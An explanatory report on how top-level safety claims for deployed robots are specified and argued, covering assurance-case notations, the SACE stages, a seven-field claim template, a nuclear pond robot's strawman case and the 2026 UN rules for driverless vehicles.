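# Top-Level Deployment Claims for Robots: What They Must Specify and How They Are Supported

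## What a deployment claim for a robot is

A deployment claim is a statement, made before a robot goes to work, that the robot is safe enough for that work. The claim may come from the manufacturer, the firm that installs the robot, or the company whose warehouse or hospital it will move through. In industries with long experience of dangerous machinery, this is the top-level claim in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a claim about a system is true.

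A deployment claim can be as short as "this robot is safe", but nobody can test that claim. Suppose a robot cart is carrying bins through a warehouse at 1.5 metres per second when a person steps out from between two racks 1.2 metres ahead. The cart's stopping distance is d = vt + v²/(2a), where v is its speed, t is the delay before the brakes act and a is the deceleration. With a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the cart stops in 0.86 metres and the person is unhurt.

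A claim that a robot is safe must specify which software it runs, where it operates and who controls it, because each of these can change how far the cart travels before it stops. A software update that spends 0.3 seconds longer on each camera image lengthens the stop to 1.31 metres, and the cart hits the person. On a wet floor that halves the braking, the cart needs 1.43 metres even with the old software. If a remote operator may raise the speed limit to 3 metres per second, it needs 2.85 metres on a dry floor. The cart's nameplate could be the same in every case, so a tester asked to check "this robot is safe" would not know which case to test.

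Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, make the same complaint about the claim "the system is adequately safe". It is too vague, or too far from anything measurable, for evidence to support or refute it directly, so whoever makes it has to break it into narrower claims until they can be checked against evidence. A usable claim must name more than version, place and control, and the templates in the next section give the full list.

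### The parts of an assurance case

ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2, *Systems and software engineering* (2022), defines an assurance case as an auditable artefact that provides a "convincing and sound argument for a claim" from tangible evidence, within a given context. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety. The top-level claim is the single statement that everything else in the case must support. A subclaim is a narrower statement that supports the top-level claim and needs argument or evidence of its own.

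Context, such as definitions, the site plan and the list of known hazards, fixes what the words of a claim refer to. An assumption is a statement that the author relies on without proving it. Evidence is the factual material at the bottom of the argument, such as test reports, design documents and operating records. Under the standard, each item of evidence must also state its scope, uncertainty and assumptions. For example, if the cart's braking was tested on dry concrete, the report must state that its scope is dry concrete.

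The standard's note takes the word "sound" in that definition from logic, where an argument is sound only if every premise is true and the conclusion follows necessarily from the premises. An argument based on forty braking tests of a cart can't be sound in this sense if its conclusion covers the cart's next million trips. The body of the standard more workably calls for arguments that establish their claims to a specified level of confidence.

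The standard also sets no requirement for the quality of a case's contents and does not restrict the choice of top-level claim. One of its sample claims is that a memory board fails fewer than 10⁻³ times a year, which an engineer can check. Another is that a safety panel considers all hazards appropriately managed, which could be true even if the panel were wrong. A robot firm could therefore comply fully with the standard and still choose a weak top-level claim.

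### Drawing the argument

Prose hides gaps in an argument, so engineers often draw it. The most common way, according to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York began in the early 1990s. Its current definition is SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club in Britain. In GSN a claim is a "goal" and a reference to evidence is a "solution". Five nodes are enough to show part of a case for the cart:

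- G1, a goal, drawn as a rectangle: "The cart, running software 4.2, is acceptably safe to carry bins in aisles 1 to 12 on the night shift."
- S1, a strategy, drawn as a parallelogram: "Argue over each hazard in the site hazard log."
- C1, a context: "Site hazard log, issue 7."
- G2, a second goal: "The cart stops before touching a person who steps out 1.2 metres ahead."
- Sn1, a solution, drawn as a circle: "Report of forty braking runs on dry concrete."

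The solid-headed arrows from G1 to S1, S1 to G2 and G2 to Sn1 mean "supported by". The hollow-headed arrow from S1 to C1 means "in context of".

The reason for drawing the argument is to let a reviewer find its faults quickly. S1 covers every hazard in the log, but only one hazard has a goal under S1. G2 doesn't specify the floor condition, but all the runs in Sn1 took place on a dry floor. The drawing also lacks a sixth node for the assumption that the log contains all credible hazards. If that assumption is false, G1 can be false even if the rest of the drawing has no faults. SCSC's standard is explicit that using GSN does not establish the truth of an argument.

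The notation also doesn't show how much confidence each piece of support adds. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) describes GSN's meaning as still largely informal, including how several pieces of support combine when they depend on one another. If the cart's maker adds a second braking report from the same track and crew, the drawing gains a circle, but the reader has to judge whether the new report adds any confidence.

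The main alternative to GSN, Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), has three basic kinds of node. A GSN goal corresponds to a claim, a solution to evidence and a strategy, roughly, to an argument. GSN has a separate symbol for an assumption, whereas CAE treats an assumption as a claim that the author asserts without justification. CAE also uses side claims, which state why a step in the argument is legitimate. The side claim linking the braking report to G2 would be that forty runs on dry concrete represent the floors of aisles 1 to 12, which looks doubtful once it is written out. Bloomfield and colleagues say that they often omit side claims from their own diagrams for brevity, but that a real case would have to state and justify them.

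The choice between CAE and GSN depends partly on audience and scale. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) uses CAE because its symbols are simpler for newcomers. *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019) points out that CAE, unlike GSN, doesn't support modules, which let different teams maintain separate parts of a large argument.

Both notations now include a way to record objections. Safety engineers call a reason why a claim might fail a defeater, and Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite of the claim, such as a video of the cart running into a test dummy. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. For example, every dummy in the braking tests may have worn a reflective vest.

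### From nuclear licensing to robots

The British nuclear industry first adopted safety cases for licensing in 1965, in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this as part of a shift in regulation from prescribing rules to setting goals. Developers and operators, who are best placed to choose how to meet the regulator's goals, have to show that they meet them.

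Early safety cases for nuclear plants were narratives about the design. In the late 1970s, British engineers had to assess a reactor design whose shutdown system relied on computers. They had no good way to fit computers into such a narrative, so they required an explicit argument for why the evidence was enough. Other industries adopted safety cases after disasters, including offshore oil after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988 and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017.

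The method spread to autonomous systems for a different reason. The technology was changing faster than anyone could write detailed rules for it. The templates that Bloomfield and colleagues wrote for the British defence laboratory Dstl cover machines with machine-learning components, and one deals with changes to the system after deployment.

Safety cases are widely used, but their effectiveness is less certain than that suggests. Habli and colleagues, who favour them, acknowledge that critics have found no robust evidence that they work as a regulatory approach, and that industries adopt them because they look sensible. They also cite the review that followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in 2006, which highlighted the risk of a safety case becoming a bureaucratic exercise. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) use the term "paper safety" for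 documents that rubber-stamp a decision. To avoid this, they recommend starting the case when development starts and maintaining it until the system is retired. If a robot maker writes its case the week before delivery, it can still describe the cart's braking, but it is too late to use the case to improve the brakes.

### Component, model and deployment claims

A deployment claim is an operator's assertion that this robot, in this configuration (its exact hardware, software, model, tools and settings), may do this job in this building. A supplier's statement that the emergency-stop circuit meets a standard is not a deployment claim, and neither is a laboratory's report that the learned model controlling the arm passed a benchmark, but both may be evidence for one.

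The emergency-stop circuit's certificate is good evidence that the circuit cuts the power when someone presses the button. It does not show whether anyone can reach the button in time, or whether cutting the power makes an arm drop what it is holding. Bloomfield and colleagues note that many certification schemes for safety-critical systems rely on detailed conformance to standards, while the trend for novel technologies is towards claims about outcomes and behaviour. The argument for deploying a robot needs both, with the certificates supporting its lower-level claims.

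Benchmark results mislead more easily, because they concern the robot's behaviour and come as a percentage. Suppose an arm completes 490 of 500 benchmark tasks. Its score of 98 per cent counts a missed grasp and a thrown bin equally as failures. If nobody was harmed in any of the 500 tasks, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the rate of harm is still about 0.6 per cent, since the limit is about 3/n for an event that does not occur in n independent trials. At 1,000 tasks a day, that limit corresponds to six injuries a day, so the result rules out very little even if the benchmark matches the job perfectly.

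A benchmark result seldom supports a claim about a workplace by itself. In CAE terms, moving from one to the other is a substitution, which replaces a claim about one object with a claim about an equivalent one. The side claim has to establish that equivalence by showing that the workplace has the same arm, gripper and cameras, similar objects and lighting, and similar people nearby. Habli and colleagues similarly divide their argument into one part on the AI model and another on the wider system, including its hazards, monitoring and human oversight. They do so because AI systems usually combine models with ordinary software, hardware and human operators, so the model's properties alone cannot establish whether the whole system is safe.

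### Hazard, risk and harm without a fault

A deployment claim is a claim about risk, and everyday speech doesn't clearly distinguish the terms used to describe it. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as 200 kilograms of cart and bins in motion. Risk combines the likelihood of the harm with its severity. Residual risk is the risk that remains once all the safeguards are in place. For the cart, those safeguards might be a laser scanner, a speed limit and a painted walkway.

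As long as the cart moves, the residual risk is above zero, so the claim needs an acceptable-risk criterion, a stated test of whether that risk is low enough to deploy. A firm that sets the acceptable level after seeing its test results can always choose one that the cart meets. Feakins and colleagues describe the usual work of risk management, in which engineers identify hazards and hazardous events, assess, control and monitor the risks, set an acceptable level and document the result.

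The criterion also has to specify what it counts. One sample claim in ISO/IEC/IEEE's standard is that a specific hazard has a probability below 10⁻³ of occurring in a year. That is a low probability for a single cart, but across a fleet of 2,000 carts it allows up to two occurrences a year on average.

A robot can cause harm because a part fails or even when every part meets its specification. If the cart's scanner dies and the cart drives on, a part has failed, and a second scanner would help. But if both scanners work and sweep the aisle 20 centimetres above the floor, their beams will pass under the forks of a forklift parked with its forks raised to chest height, and the cart will drive into them. A third scanner at the same height would not help. Aircraft certifiers faced this problem in the late 1970s, when software had become complex enough for design errors to be a concern. Until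 then, they had attributed failures to components and established each component's reliability by statistical testing.

Learned controllers make it harder to foresee harm that occurs without a fault. In a hand-programmed controller, engineers write the rules that turn sensor readings into movement, and a reviewer can find the line of code that limits the robot's speed near people. A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the red bin on the shelf", and outputs the robot's movements. Its behaviour comes from parameters set in training, so there may be no such line. A newly trained version may also move differently on the same instruction, even when every motor, camera and cable is working properly.

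## Two templates: what the claim must name and how subclaims are arranged

Two templates for robot safety arguments came out in July 2026. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists what a top-level claim must name and which subclaims belong under it. The survey covers embodied AI, which acts through a physical body, and comes from Xspark AI and universities in Beijing, Hong Kong and Guangzhou. In *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) at the University of York build the argument in stages as engineers develop the robot. Their version 1.1 updates a first issue from 2022.

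### The seven fields of the claim

Yang and colleagues tie every claim to a particular robot doing particular work, and they list seven fields for a firm to fill in. If the firm leaves one blank, a good test result can support a false claim.

The claim must first name the system and model versions. Suppose a supplier updates a warehouse arm to a new checkpoint, a saved version of a trained model's parameters. The arm looks the same and may score better on average, but every grasp test on file was run on the old checkpoint. If the claim doesn't name a checkpoint, nobody has a reason to ask whether those tests still apply. The same is true of new motor firmware or a change to the control software.

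The task distribution is the tasks the robot will do and how often each comes up. An arm might drop 1 in 1,000 cardboard boxes and 1 in 20 glass bottles. On a test set with 5 per cent bottles, it drops 0.35 per cent of items. At a drinks warehouse where half the items are bottles, the same arm drops 2.6 per cent, about seven times the rate. A claim that the arm "picks and places items" would cover both sites.

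The third field is embodiment and tools. Yang and colleagues warn that although knowledge about objects may carry over from one robot to another, braking, payload, contact forces and safety thresholds depend on the robot's body. If a firm replaces a robot arm's suction cup with a blade for opening cartons, a movement that used to nudge a worker's hand now cuts it, even though the software hasn't changed.

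Yang and colleagues reject operating-domain labels such as "indoor operation" because they omit variables that change the risk. They want the boundary to cover object types, workspace, kinds of contact, distance to people, communications and supervision. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AIBased Mobile* (2026), a hazard analysis of a robot that carries goods in a logistics centre, gives a more useful description. It specifies an indoor warehouse with a structured layout, a maximum speed of 2.0 metres per second, and a laser scanner that has a range of 25 metres and sweeps 30 times a second. An engineer can check a speed log against the limit, or work out that the robot moves up to about 7 centimetres between sweeps.

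The authority structure defines who or what may command, approve, override, stop and restart the robot. For example, an arm might stop because a technician is reaching behind it, and a remote operator who sees only the front camera might restart it. Every part would have worked as designed, and the operator would have broken no rule, because nobody had written one about restarting. Yang and colleagues also want every transfer of control to be explicit, since otherwise each party may expect the other to act.

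A claim needs both of the last two fields, capability requirements and acceptable-risk criteria. A claim with only a risk limit can be true of a useless robot, because a cart that never leaves its charger meets any limit on collisions. A claim with only a capability requirement is worse, because a cart can meet it by driving too close to people. Without a risk criterion, managers can also disagree about whether ten light contacts in 1,000 trips is a pass or a failure.

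The fields remain useful once the robot is at work, because a runtime check can enforce only the limits that someone has written down. Yang and colleagues describe a check called runtime admission, which compares each requested task with the conditions of the claim before the robot may start. It covers the robot's configuration and health, the surroundings, the permissions, the available fallbacks and whether the evidence is still valid. The check can allow, restrict or refuse the task, or refer it to someone with more authority. For example, an arm that engineers tested in an empty cell might run slowly when a person is near, and not at all after a safety sensor fails.

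### Seven subclaims and four kinds of evidence

Under the top-level claim, Yang and colleagues place seven subclaims. They name them without spelling out the wording, but for a warehouse arm they might read as follows:

- Model behaviour: the learned model proposes suitable movements for the named tasks and signals when it is unsure.
- Physical limits: the arm stays within its limits on force, speed and reach, whatever the model proposes.
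- Fault containment: a dead camera or a late message doesn't lead to a dangerous movement.
- Cybersecurity: an outsider can't move the arm, for example by replaying an old command or holding up a sign with instructions in front of its camera.
- Recovery: after a problem the arm reaches a safe state, and it restarts only once the cause is gone.
- Human interaction: people nearby can reach the stop button, and have the time and information to use it.
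- Deployment monitoring: someone or something notices that conditions have left the operating domain while there is still time to act.

These subclaims can look independent when they aren't. Suppose the arm's force limiter and its fault detector each fail once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, they coincide once in a million demands. But if both devices depend on the same power supply, and it fails once in 10,000 demands, they fail together at least a hundred times as often. Yang and colleagues therefore want the argument to show which assumptions the evidence shares and which single causes could defeat several safeguards.

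They sort the evidence into four kinds. Formal evidence is mathematical proof, for example that an arm never enters a marked zone. It is only as good as the match between the arm and its mathematical model. *Assurance Cases*, from the American research institute SRI, describes formal verification as establishing that one formal model is consistent with another, and treats the result as one item of evidence in a larger case. Statistical evidence, such as a confidence interval on the rate of dropped bottles, is valid only if the sample resembles the real work.

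Empirical evidence comes from benchmarks, simulations, physical trials and tests in which engineers deliberately introduce faults. It reveals little about situations that nobody tried. Operational evidence comes from actual use and is the most realistic of the four. However, a site may have no recorded injuries because it ran the robot for only a few hours, or because of cautious staff, poor reporting or good luck.

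Builders of autonomous vehicles have tried several of these as their main argument. In *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, Kane, Black and Koopman (2019) collected lessons from credible and faulty arguments they had observed. The common approaches they describe include field testing, simulation, formal verification and "proven in use". Yang and colleagues think no single kind is enough. A physical trial can expose a wrong assumption in a proof, such as that the brakes are stronger than they are, and a proof can cover a rare combination of speed and position that no trial reached.

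### Counting safe successes

Robot developers usually report how often a robot completes its task, which counts a success through dangerous behaviour as a success. Yang and colleagues propose the safe-success rate instead:

SSR = (trials in which the robot completes the task with no unacceptable violation) / (all evaluated trials)

A violation can be physical, such as hitting a person, but it can also be a breach of procedure or authority. Suppose that 1,000 trials of an arm turn out like this:

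| | No unacceptable violation | Unacceptable violation |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 840 (safe success) | 60 (unsafe success) |
| Task not completed | 90 (safe failure) | 10 (unsafe failure) |

The arm completes 900 tasks, so its completion rate is 90 per cent, but its safe-success rate is 84 per cent. One in fifteen completed tasks involves a violation, which the completion rate doesn't show.

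The safe-success rate can also mislead. A second arm with 840 safe successes and 160 safe failures scores 84 per cent, the same as the first arm, although it committed no violations and the first committed 70. Yang and colleagues therefore want developers to report all four outcomes, the severity of the violations and the worst outcome observed. They also want safe failures split into justified and needless stops, because an arm that keeps refusing ordinary work is safe but of little use.

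The result also depends on how the developer defines "unacceptable". If the developer decides after the trials that 40 of the 60 unsafe successes were trivial, the rate rises from 84 to 88 per cent without any change to the arm. This is another reason to set the acceptable-risk criterion before the trials.

### Levels T0 to T5

Yang and colleagues also grade how strong a claim the evidence can support, on a scale of six levels:

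| Level | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| T0, none | No deployment claim, however impressive the demonstration |
| T1, constrained | Narrow, mostly predefined behaviour within independent physical limits, under continuous human supervision |
| T2, partial | Selected skills with monitoring, where timely human help is still part of the safety argument |
| T3, conditional | A complete task, including recovery from specified problems, under validated conditions |
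| T4, high | Several tasks, with a defined set of foreseeable failures handled without immediate human help |
| T5, sustained | A claim that stays justified as models, tasks and sites change, through a controlled process of review |

The levels apply to a robot in a given job, so the same arm can be at T3 in one warehouse and T1 in another. A narrow industrial machine may reach T4 within tight limits, while a robot with a very general model may stay at T1 or T2 because nobody monitors it properly. The level can also fall, for example when evidence expires or an incident remains unexplained.

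An assessor looks at five dimensions: capability, safety and residual risk, system assurance, evidence, and governance during deployment. The overall level can't exceed that of the least adequately supported safety-critical dimension. Suppose a robot arm merits T4 for capability and T3 for safety, system assurance and evidence, but only T1 for governance, because its owner installs model updates without retesting. Averaging the levels would give 2.8, but the rule puts the arm at T1. This makes more sense because the next update could invalidate the evidence behind the other levels.

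Yang and colleagues call their proposed scheme non-normative, meaning that nobody has to follow it, and say it is not a certification scheme. They set no numerical thresholds, leaving those and the acceptable residual risk to standards for each industry. Two assessors could therefore apply the weakest-dimension rule correctly and still disagree about whether a given arm's governance deserves T1 or T2.

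### SACE: a claim from each engineering stage

Hawkins and colleagues start from the claim that the autonomous system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. They split it into a claim about operation inside a defined context and a claim about what happens outside it. Eight stages of engineering work then each contribute a claim, which in plain words are:

| Stage | Claim |
|---|---|
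| 1. Operating context | The description of where and how the robot works is complete and correct. |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | The engineers have identified all the hazardous scenarios in that context. |
| 3. Safe operating concept | If the robot behaves as the concept specifies, the risk from each of those scenarios is sufficiently low. |
| 4. Safety requirements | The requirements at each level of the design preserve the intent of the level above. |
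| 5. Design | The design at each level allows the robot to meet its requirements. |
| 6. Hazardous failures | The engineers have found and dealt with the dangerous failures that the design itself could introduce. |
| 7. Out-of-context operation | The robot remains sufficiently safe if it leaves its operating context. |
| 8. Verification | Tests or proofs demonstrate that the robot meets each safety requirement. |

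One of their running examples is a robot that delivers small packages around an office. In stage 1, the engineers write down what the robot does on its own, which excludes loading packages because a person does that. They also describe its surroundings. The entry "walls" is too coarse because a laser scanner may not detect a translucent wall, so the entry has to include the material. Too much detail is also a problem, because ten features with three possible values each already give 59,049 combinations to analyse.

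In Stage 2, the engineers look at each of the robot's decision points and combine what is really there, what the robot believes is there and what it could do next. If an object is in the office robot's path and the robot knows it, driving on leads to a collision, slowing down leads to a milder collision and steering around the object is safe. Even stopping is a possible hazard, because it may block the corridor. If the robot doesn't know the object is there, it has no reason to steer around it and will probably collide with it at full speed.

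In stage 3, the engineers specify how the whole robot must behave to keep those scenarios from causing harm. They may also define a smaller operating domain for when something breaks. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a passenger shuttle that loses its long-range sensors and continues slowly to a safe place using its short-range ones.

Requirements for the whole robot then have to become requirements for its parts, and their meaning can change in the process. For example, the warehouse cart travels at 1.5 metres per second and must stop within 1.2 metres. If it decelerates at 2 metres per second squared, the total delay before braking can be at most about 0.42 seconds. If the camera team and the software team each treat 0.4 seconds as their own allowance, both can meet their requirement, but the delays add up to 0.8 seconds and the cart needs 1.76 metres to stop. Stage 4 is meant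 to catch this kind of error.

The design in stage 5 may include backup components, but Hawkins and colleagues warn that identical components share the same weaknesses, so the backups must be of a different type. In stage 6, engineers look for new dangers in the chosen design by going through a list of prompts such as "less" (the robot detects fewer objects than there are) and "erroneous but credible". For the office robot, this could reveal that the object detector misses translucent walls. The engineers might then add a different type of sensor, but they must repeat the analysis because the new sensor can fail in its own way.

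Stage 7 exists because a robot can leave its operating context without detecting that it has. Hawkins and colleagues describe a farm robot that may work in rain but not snow, and has no clear way to detect when sleet has become snow. A safety margin helps with boundaries like this. A drone that can fly in winds of up to 15 kilometres per hour might use 12 as its limit. The engineers also need a plan for minimising risk outside the context, and handing control to a person is often a poor one. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers took around 35 seconds to regain steady steering after taking over from an automated car.

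For verification, they weigh testing against formal proof. Tests can use the real robot but never cover every situation. Proofs cover every state of a model, but the model may differ from the robot. They recommend using formal methods with caution and in combination with testing. Most of the changes in version 1.1 concern verification.

SACE applies only to a single robot and to work done before deployment, so its users need other methods for anything outside that scope, including monitoring and maintenance in service. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), which uses a nuclear inspection robot as its example, points out that when engineers separate development evidence from operating evidence in this way, the argument fragments and becomes difficult to maintain as the robot changes.

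SACE also takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given. Hawkins and colleagues show how hard the term is to define by citing a UK Law Commission public consultation on driverless cars. The consultation offered three standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no at-fault accidents, and safer than the average driver. None won a majority. A firm that follows either template must still choose and defend its own acceptable-risk criterion.

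### A pond robot's safety case

A complete robot is a better test of these stages than isolated examples. *Safety Case Framework for Autonomous Robotics for Nuclear* (Anderson, 2022) presents a "strawman" safety case, a draft for others to criticise. *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (Anderson and Dennis, 2023) later explained it. The hypothetical robot would use machine learning and explicit rules to survey a pond more than 10 metres deep that holds spent reactor fuel. The strawman appeared two months before the first issue of SACE, so it doesn't follow SACE, but SACE's questions still apply.

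The top-level claim is that the robot is adequately safe to map the pond without operator intervention, in the environment that the assumptions define. "Adequately safe" means that the risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, the usual test in British nuclear regulation. The claim names a task, an authority arrangement and a risk criterion, but it can't name a software version because there is no software.

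The strawman's main safety argument is *Argument A1.2.2 All relevant safety requirements have been identified*, and its four subclaims largely match SACE's stages. The subclaim that the hazards are known and have mitigations corresponds to stages 2 and 3, the subclaim that the requirements are correct to stage 4, and the subclaim that the robot meets them to stages 5, 6 and 8. The fourth subclaim, that the robot operates within an adequate safety management system, has no corresponding stage because it concerns the period after deployment.

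Anderson and Dennis offer two methods for dealing with the hazard of collision. The simpler one surrounds the robot with "cat's whiskers", thin feelers that cut power to the propellers when they touch something. SACE's analysis of decisions shows why this is appealing. If the robot's image classifier misses a fuel rack ahead, the robot carries on as if the water were clear. The whiskers still stop the propellers when they touch the rack, because they don't depend on the robot's model of its surroundings.

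The more ambitious method lets the robot steer away from obstacles. An image classifier and a separate collision sensor both look for obstacles, and if either detects one, a rule-based controller steers the robot away. If the classifier misses a fraction p of obstacles, the sensor misses a fraction q, and the misses are independent, both miss an obstacle with probability p × q. But Anderson and Dennis judged that it wasn't yet feasible to make a safety claim for a learned classifier, so the case has to treat p as 1 and rely on q alone. If the sensor misses 1 obstacle in 100, the case can't claim a lower miss rate than that, even if the classifier catches nearly everything. In 2023 Anderson and Dennis considered the whisker method usable immediately, while the steering method still lacked suitable languages and tools.

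The strawman's assumptions, in *Other O1.1 Assumptions*, limit the case to risks from the robot's physical presence and movement. They exclude risks from the data it collects and from how people analyse that data. Yet the robot's whole job is to make a map. If the map shows open water where there is a fuel rack, a crew could lower equipment onto the rack, and the case would not address that risk. SACE's first stage would require the engineers to justify leaving the map out of a description of what the robot does.

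Another assumption is that the hazards in the environment are known, which comes close to assuming what the first subclaim is supposed to establish. SACE instead treats this as a claim that needs evidence, such as an independent review of the list of scenarios or simulations that search for missing ones.

The assumptions also call for separate safety cases for commissioning, operation, recovery, maintenance and disposal. The list gives no reasons, but Anderson and Dennis require engineers to identify hazards for every phase of the robot's life and every task, and the pond robot's hazards differ between phases. During operation, the danger is that the robot hits something, and the whiskers protect against that. During recovery, the robot may have stopped working and workers have to haul it out, so the danger is to people at the edge of a radioactive pond, whom the whiskers don't protect. During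 maintenance, a technician handles a contaminated machine and may need to disconnect the whiskers to test the propellers.

Splitting the case creates a new risk that the separate cases will rely on incompatible assumptions. In one branch of the strawman's collision claim, a failure of the safety function leads to a recovery operation, so the operation case depends on the recovery case. If the recovery team assumes that the robot can still drive to the edge, but the operation team's safe response is to cut power to the propellers, each case can look sound by itself and the robot will still be stranded. SACE's single claim about the whole operational life at least gives a reviewer a reason to check that the cases fit together.

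### Dividing by safeguard or by stage

Yang and colleagues mostly arrange their subclaims by safeguard, such as physical limits or cybersecurity, while Hawkins and colleagues arrange theirs by stage of engineering. The difference affects which mistakes a reviewer is likely to find.

The warehouse cart's scanners sweep below the raised forks of a parked forklift. A reviewer who checks the cart safeguard by safeguard may find nothing wrong, because the speed limiter, scanners and emergency stop all work. Checking by stage requires the reviewer to ask in stage 1 whether the description of the warehouse includes forklifts with raised forks, and in stage 2 what the cart would do if it encountered one. These questions make the reviewer much more likely to find the problem before a collision.

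The survey's arrangement, however, makes it harder to overlook an intruder who takes over the cart with a stolen password. SACE has no stage for cybersecurity, so its argument covers this attack only if an engineer happens to include it among the scenarios. The survey gives cybersecurity its own subclaim, so missing support for it is obvious. Arranging subclaims by safeguard also suits a company in which different teams own the brakes, the network and the learned model, because each team can see which subclaim it has to support.

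The arrangements also differ in how engineers update them when the robot changes. If a warehouse replaces an arm's gripper, engineers using the safeguard arrangement can quickly find the affected subclaims, which concern physical limits and human interaction. In SACE, the same change affects the operating context, requirements, design, failures and tests. That takes longer to work through, but the links between stages show why each test was necessary, so engineers are less likely to drop one that still matters.

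A case can use both templates. Anderson and Dennis follow the order of engineering work near the top of the pond robot's case, then sort its hazards into nuclear, conventional, physical and cybersecurity groups. Habli and colleagues use SACE to argue for the whole system and separate York guidance for the machine-learning part. For a warehouse robot, the stages seem the better main structure, because a safeguard is useful only if it addresses a hazard that somebody has identified. The seven safeguards can then serve as a checklist for anything the stages missed.

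### The problem of confirmation bias

In both templates, the team first states that the robot is safe and then looks for support, which some safety engineers think is backwards. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that safety cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to seek evidence for what one already believes and overlook evidence against it. A team that has to defend "the cart stops for people" will naturally plan tests in which the cart stops for people. She prefers to begin with how a system could cause harm. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AIBased Mobile* does this by deriving the robot's safety requirements from an analysis of unsafe actions, including ones that occur in normal operation.

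The 2006 Nimrod accident is the best-known example of a safety case failing. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and Safety Cases*, recounts that leaking fuel met an exposed hot pipe and caught fire, killing all 14 people on board. The design flaws went back 30 years. The military had outsourced a safety case for the aircraft in 2004 and 2005. It was long, but it missed obvious risks and concluded that the aircraft was safe.

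Defenders of structured arguments reply that a case should contain the doubts as well as the support. This idea is central to Assurance 2.0, an approach developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. The team actively looks for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might fail. For the office robot, a defeater might be "the scanner can't see the translucent door on the third floor". The team can refute the defeater by testing the robot at that door, add another sensor, or accept the doubt as a stated residual risk. The doubt and its resolution stay in the record, where a reviewer can challenge them.

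This answers part of Leveson's objection, because it gives people a reason to look for counter-evidence and makes it harder to bury what they find. But if the same team writes both the claim and the defeaters, it can fill the record with doubts that are easy to dismiss. Hawkins and colleagues therefore call for design reviewers independent of the designers, and suggest that high-risk systems may need reviewers from another organisation. The Nimrod safety case shows that using another organisation is not enough, since an outside contractor prepared it. The reviewers also need time, access and an explicit instruction to look for ways the robot could hurt someone.

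## Driverless vehicles: the UN regulation, Aurora and Waymo

Neither SACE nor the survey by Yang and colleagues sets an acceptable-risk criterion. On 24 June 2026 a UN forum in Geneva adopted rules for driverless vehicles that set one in words, without giving a number. The rules apply to vehicles with an automated driving system (ADS), which does all the steering, braking, accelerating and signalling. They don't cover systems that only assist a human driver.

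Two American companies had already published their own versions of such a claim. Aurora builds the driving system for long-distance trucks, and Waymo runs driverless taxis. Their documents show how a company applies a general safety claim to a particular truck on a particular road, or to an upcoming software release.

### Two sets of rules and their dates

The forum, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, voted on the same rules twice because two treaties with different members govern vehicle standards. The results have different legal effects:

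| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 agreement | 1998 agreement |
| Vote | Unanimous, with more than half of the 62 parties taking part | 13 countries in favour, including the US, China and Canada |
| Effect | Countries that apply it accept one another's approvals | Each country decides what to put into its own law |
| Start | About 30 January 2027, unless too many parties object | Whenever a country's own law says |

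Press reports disagree about when the rules start. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* put the date roughly a month after the vote. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reported that an official of the working party behind the rules told the AFP news agency to expect January 2027.

The formal notice to the treaty's parties supports the later date. The United Nations (2026) issued it on 30 July 2026, giving the parties six months to object. Regulation No. 185 fails only if more than one-fifth of them object, which means at least 13 of the 62. Otherwise it is treated as adopted and enters into force on the same day, about 30 January 2027. No authority can approve a vehicle under it until then.

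The Global Technical Regulation has no single start date for drivers or manufacturers. According to *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road safety agency, the vote establishes the regulation, and each country then starts its own process to adopt all or part of it. A country that decides it can't do so must explain why in writing.

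The law firm Sidley predicts in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* that the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and federal law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, which the text mostly isn't. China is moving faster. Its industry ministry had finished drafting a mandatory national standard by June 2026 and was seeking approval for it, according to Beijing Daily's *中国牵头制定 全球首个自动驾驶全球技术法规获批* (2026).

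### What the manufacturer has to claim

Under the UN rules, the manufacturer's top-level claim is that the ADS is free from unreasonable risk. The manufacturer must support this claim with a safety case made of claims, arguments and evidence. Sidley, describing the draft of early 2026, calls the safety case central to the regulation. The case must show that the manufacturer has defined its safety objectives, found and reduced the hazards, and tested the system enough for its intended use.

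The manufacturer must also describe the operational design domain, the driving industry's name for the operating domain. Under the draft, this description includes geographic limits, road types and conditions, speed limits, weather, lighting, other road users and traffic. A usable entry might read "streets inside the mapped boundary with limits up to 45 miles per hour, by day or night, in rain but not on flooded roads", whereas "city streets in Phoenix" would not be enough. With the fuller entry, an assessor can ask to see the night tests in rain, and the software team knows that the car needs a way to detect flooded roads.

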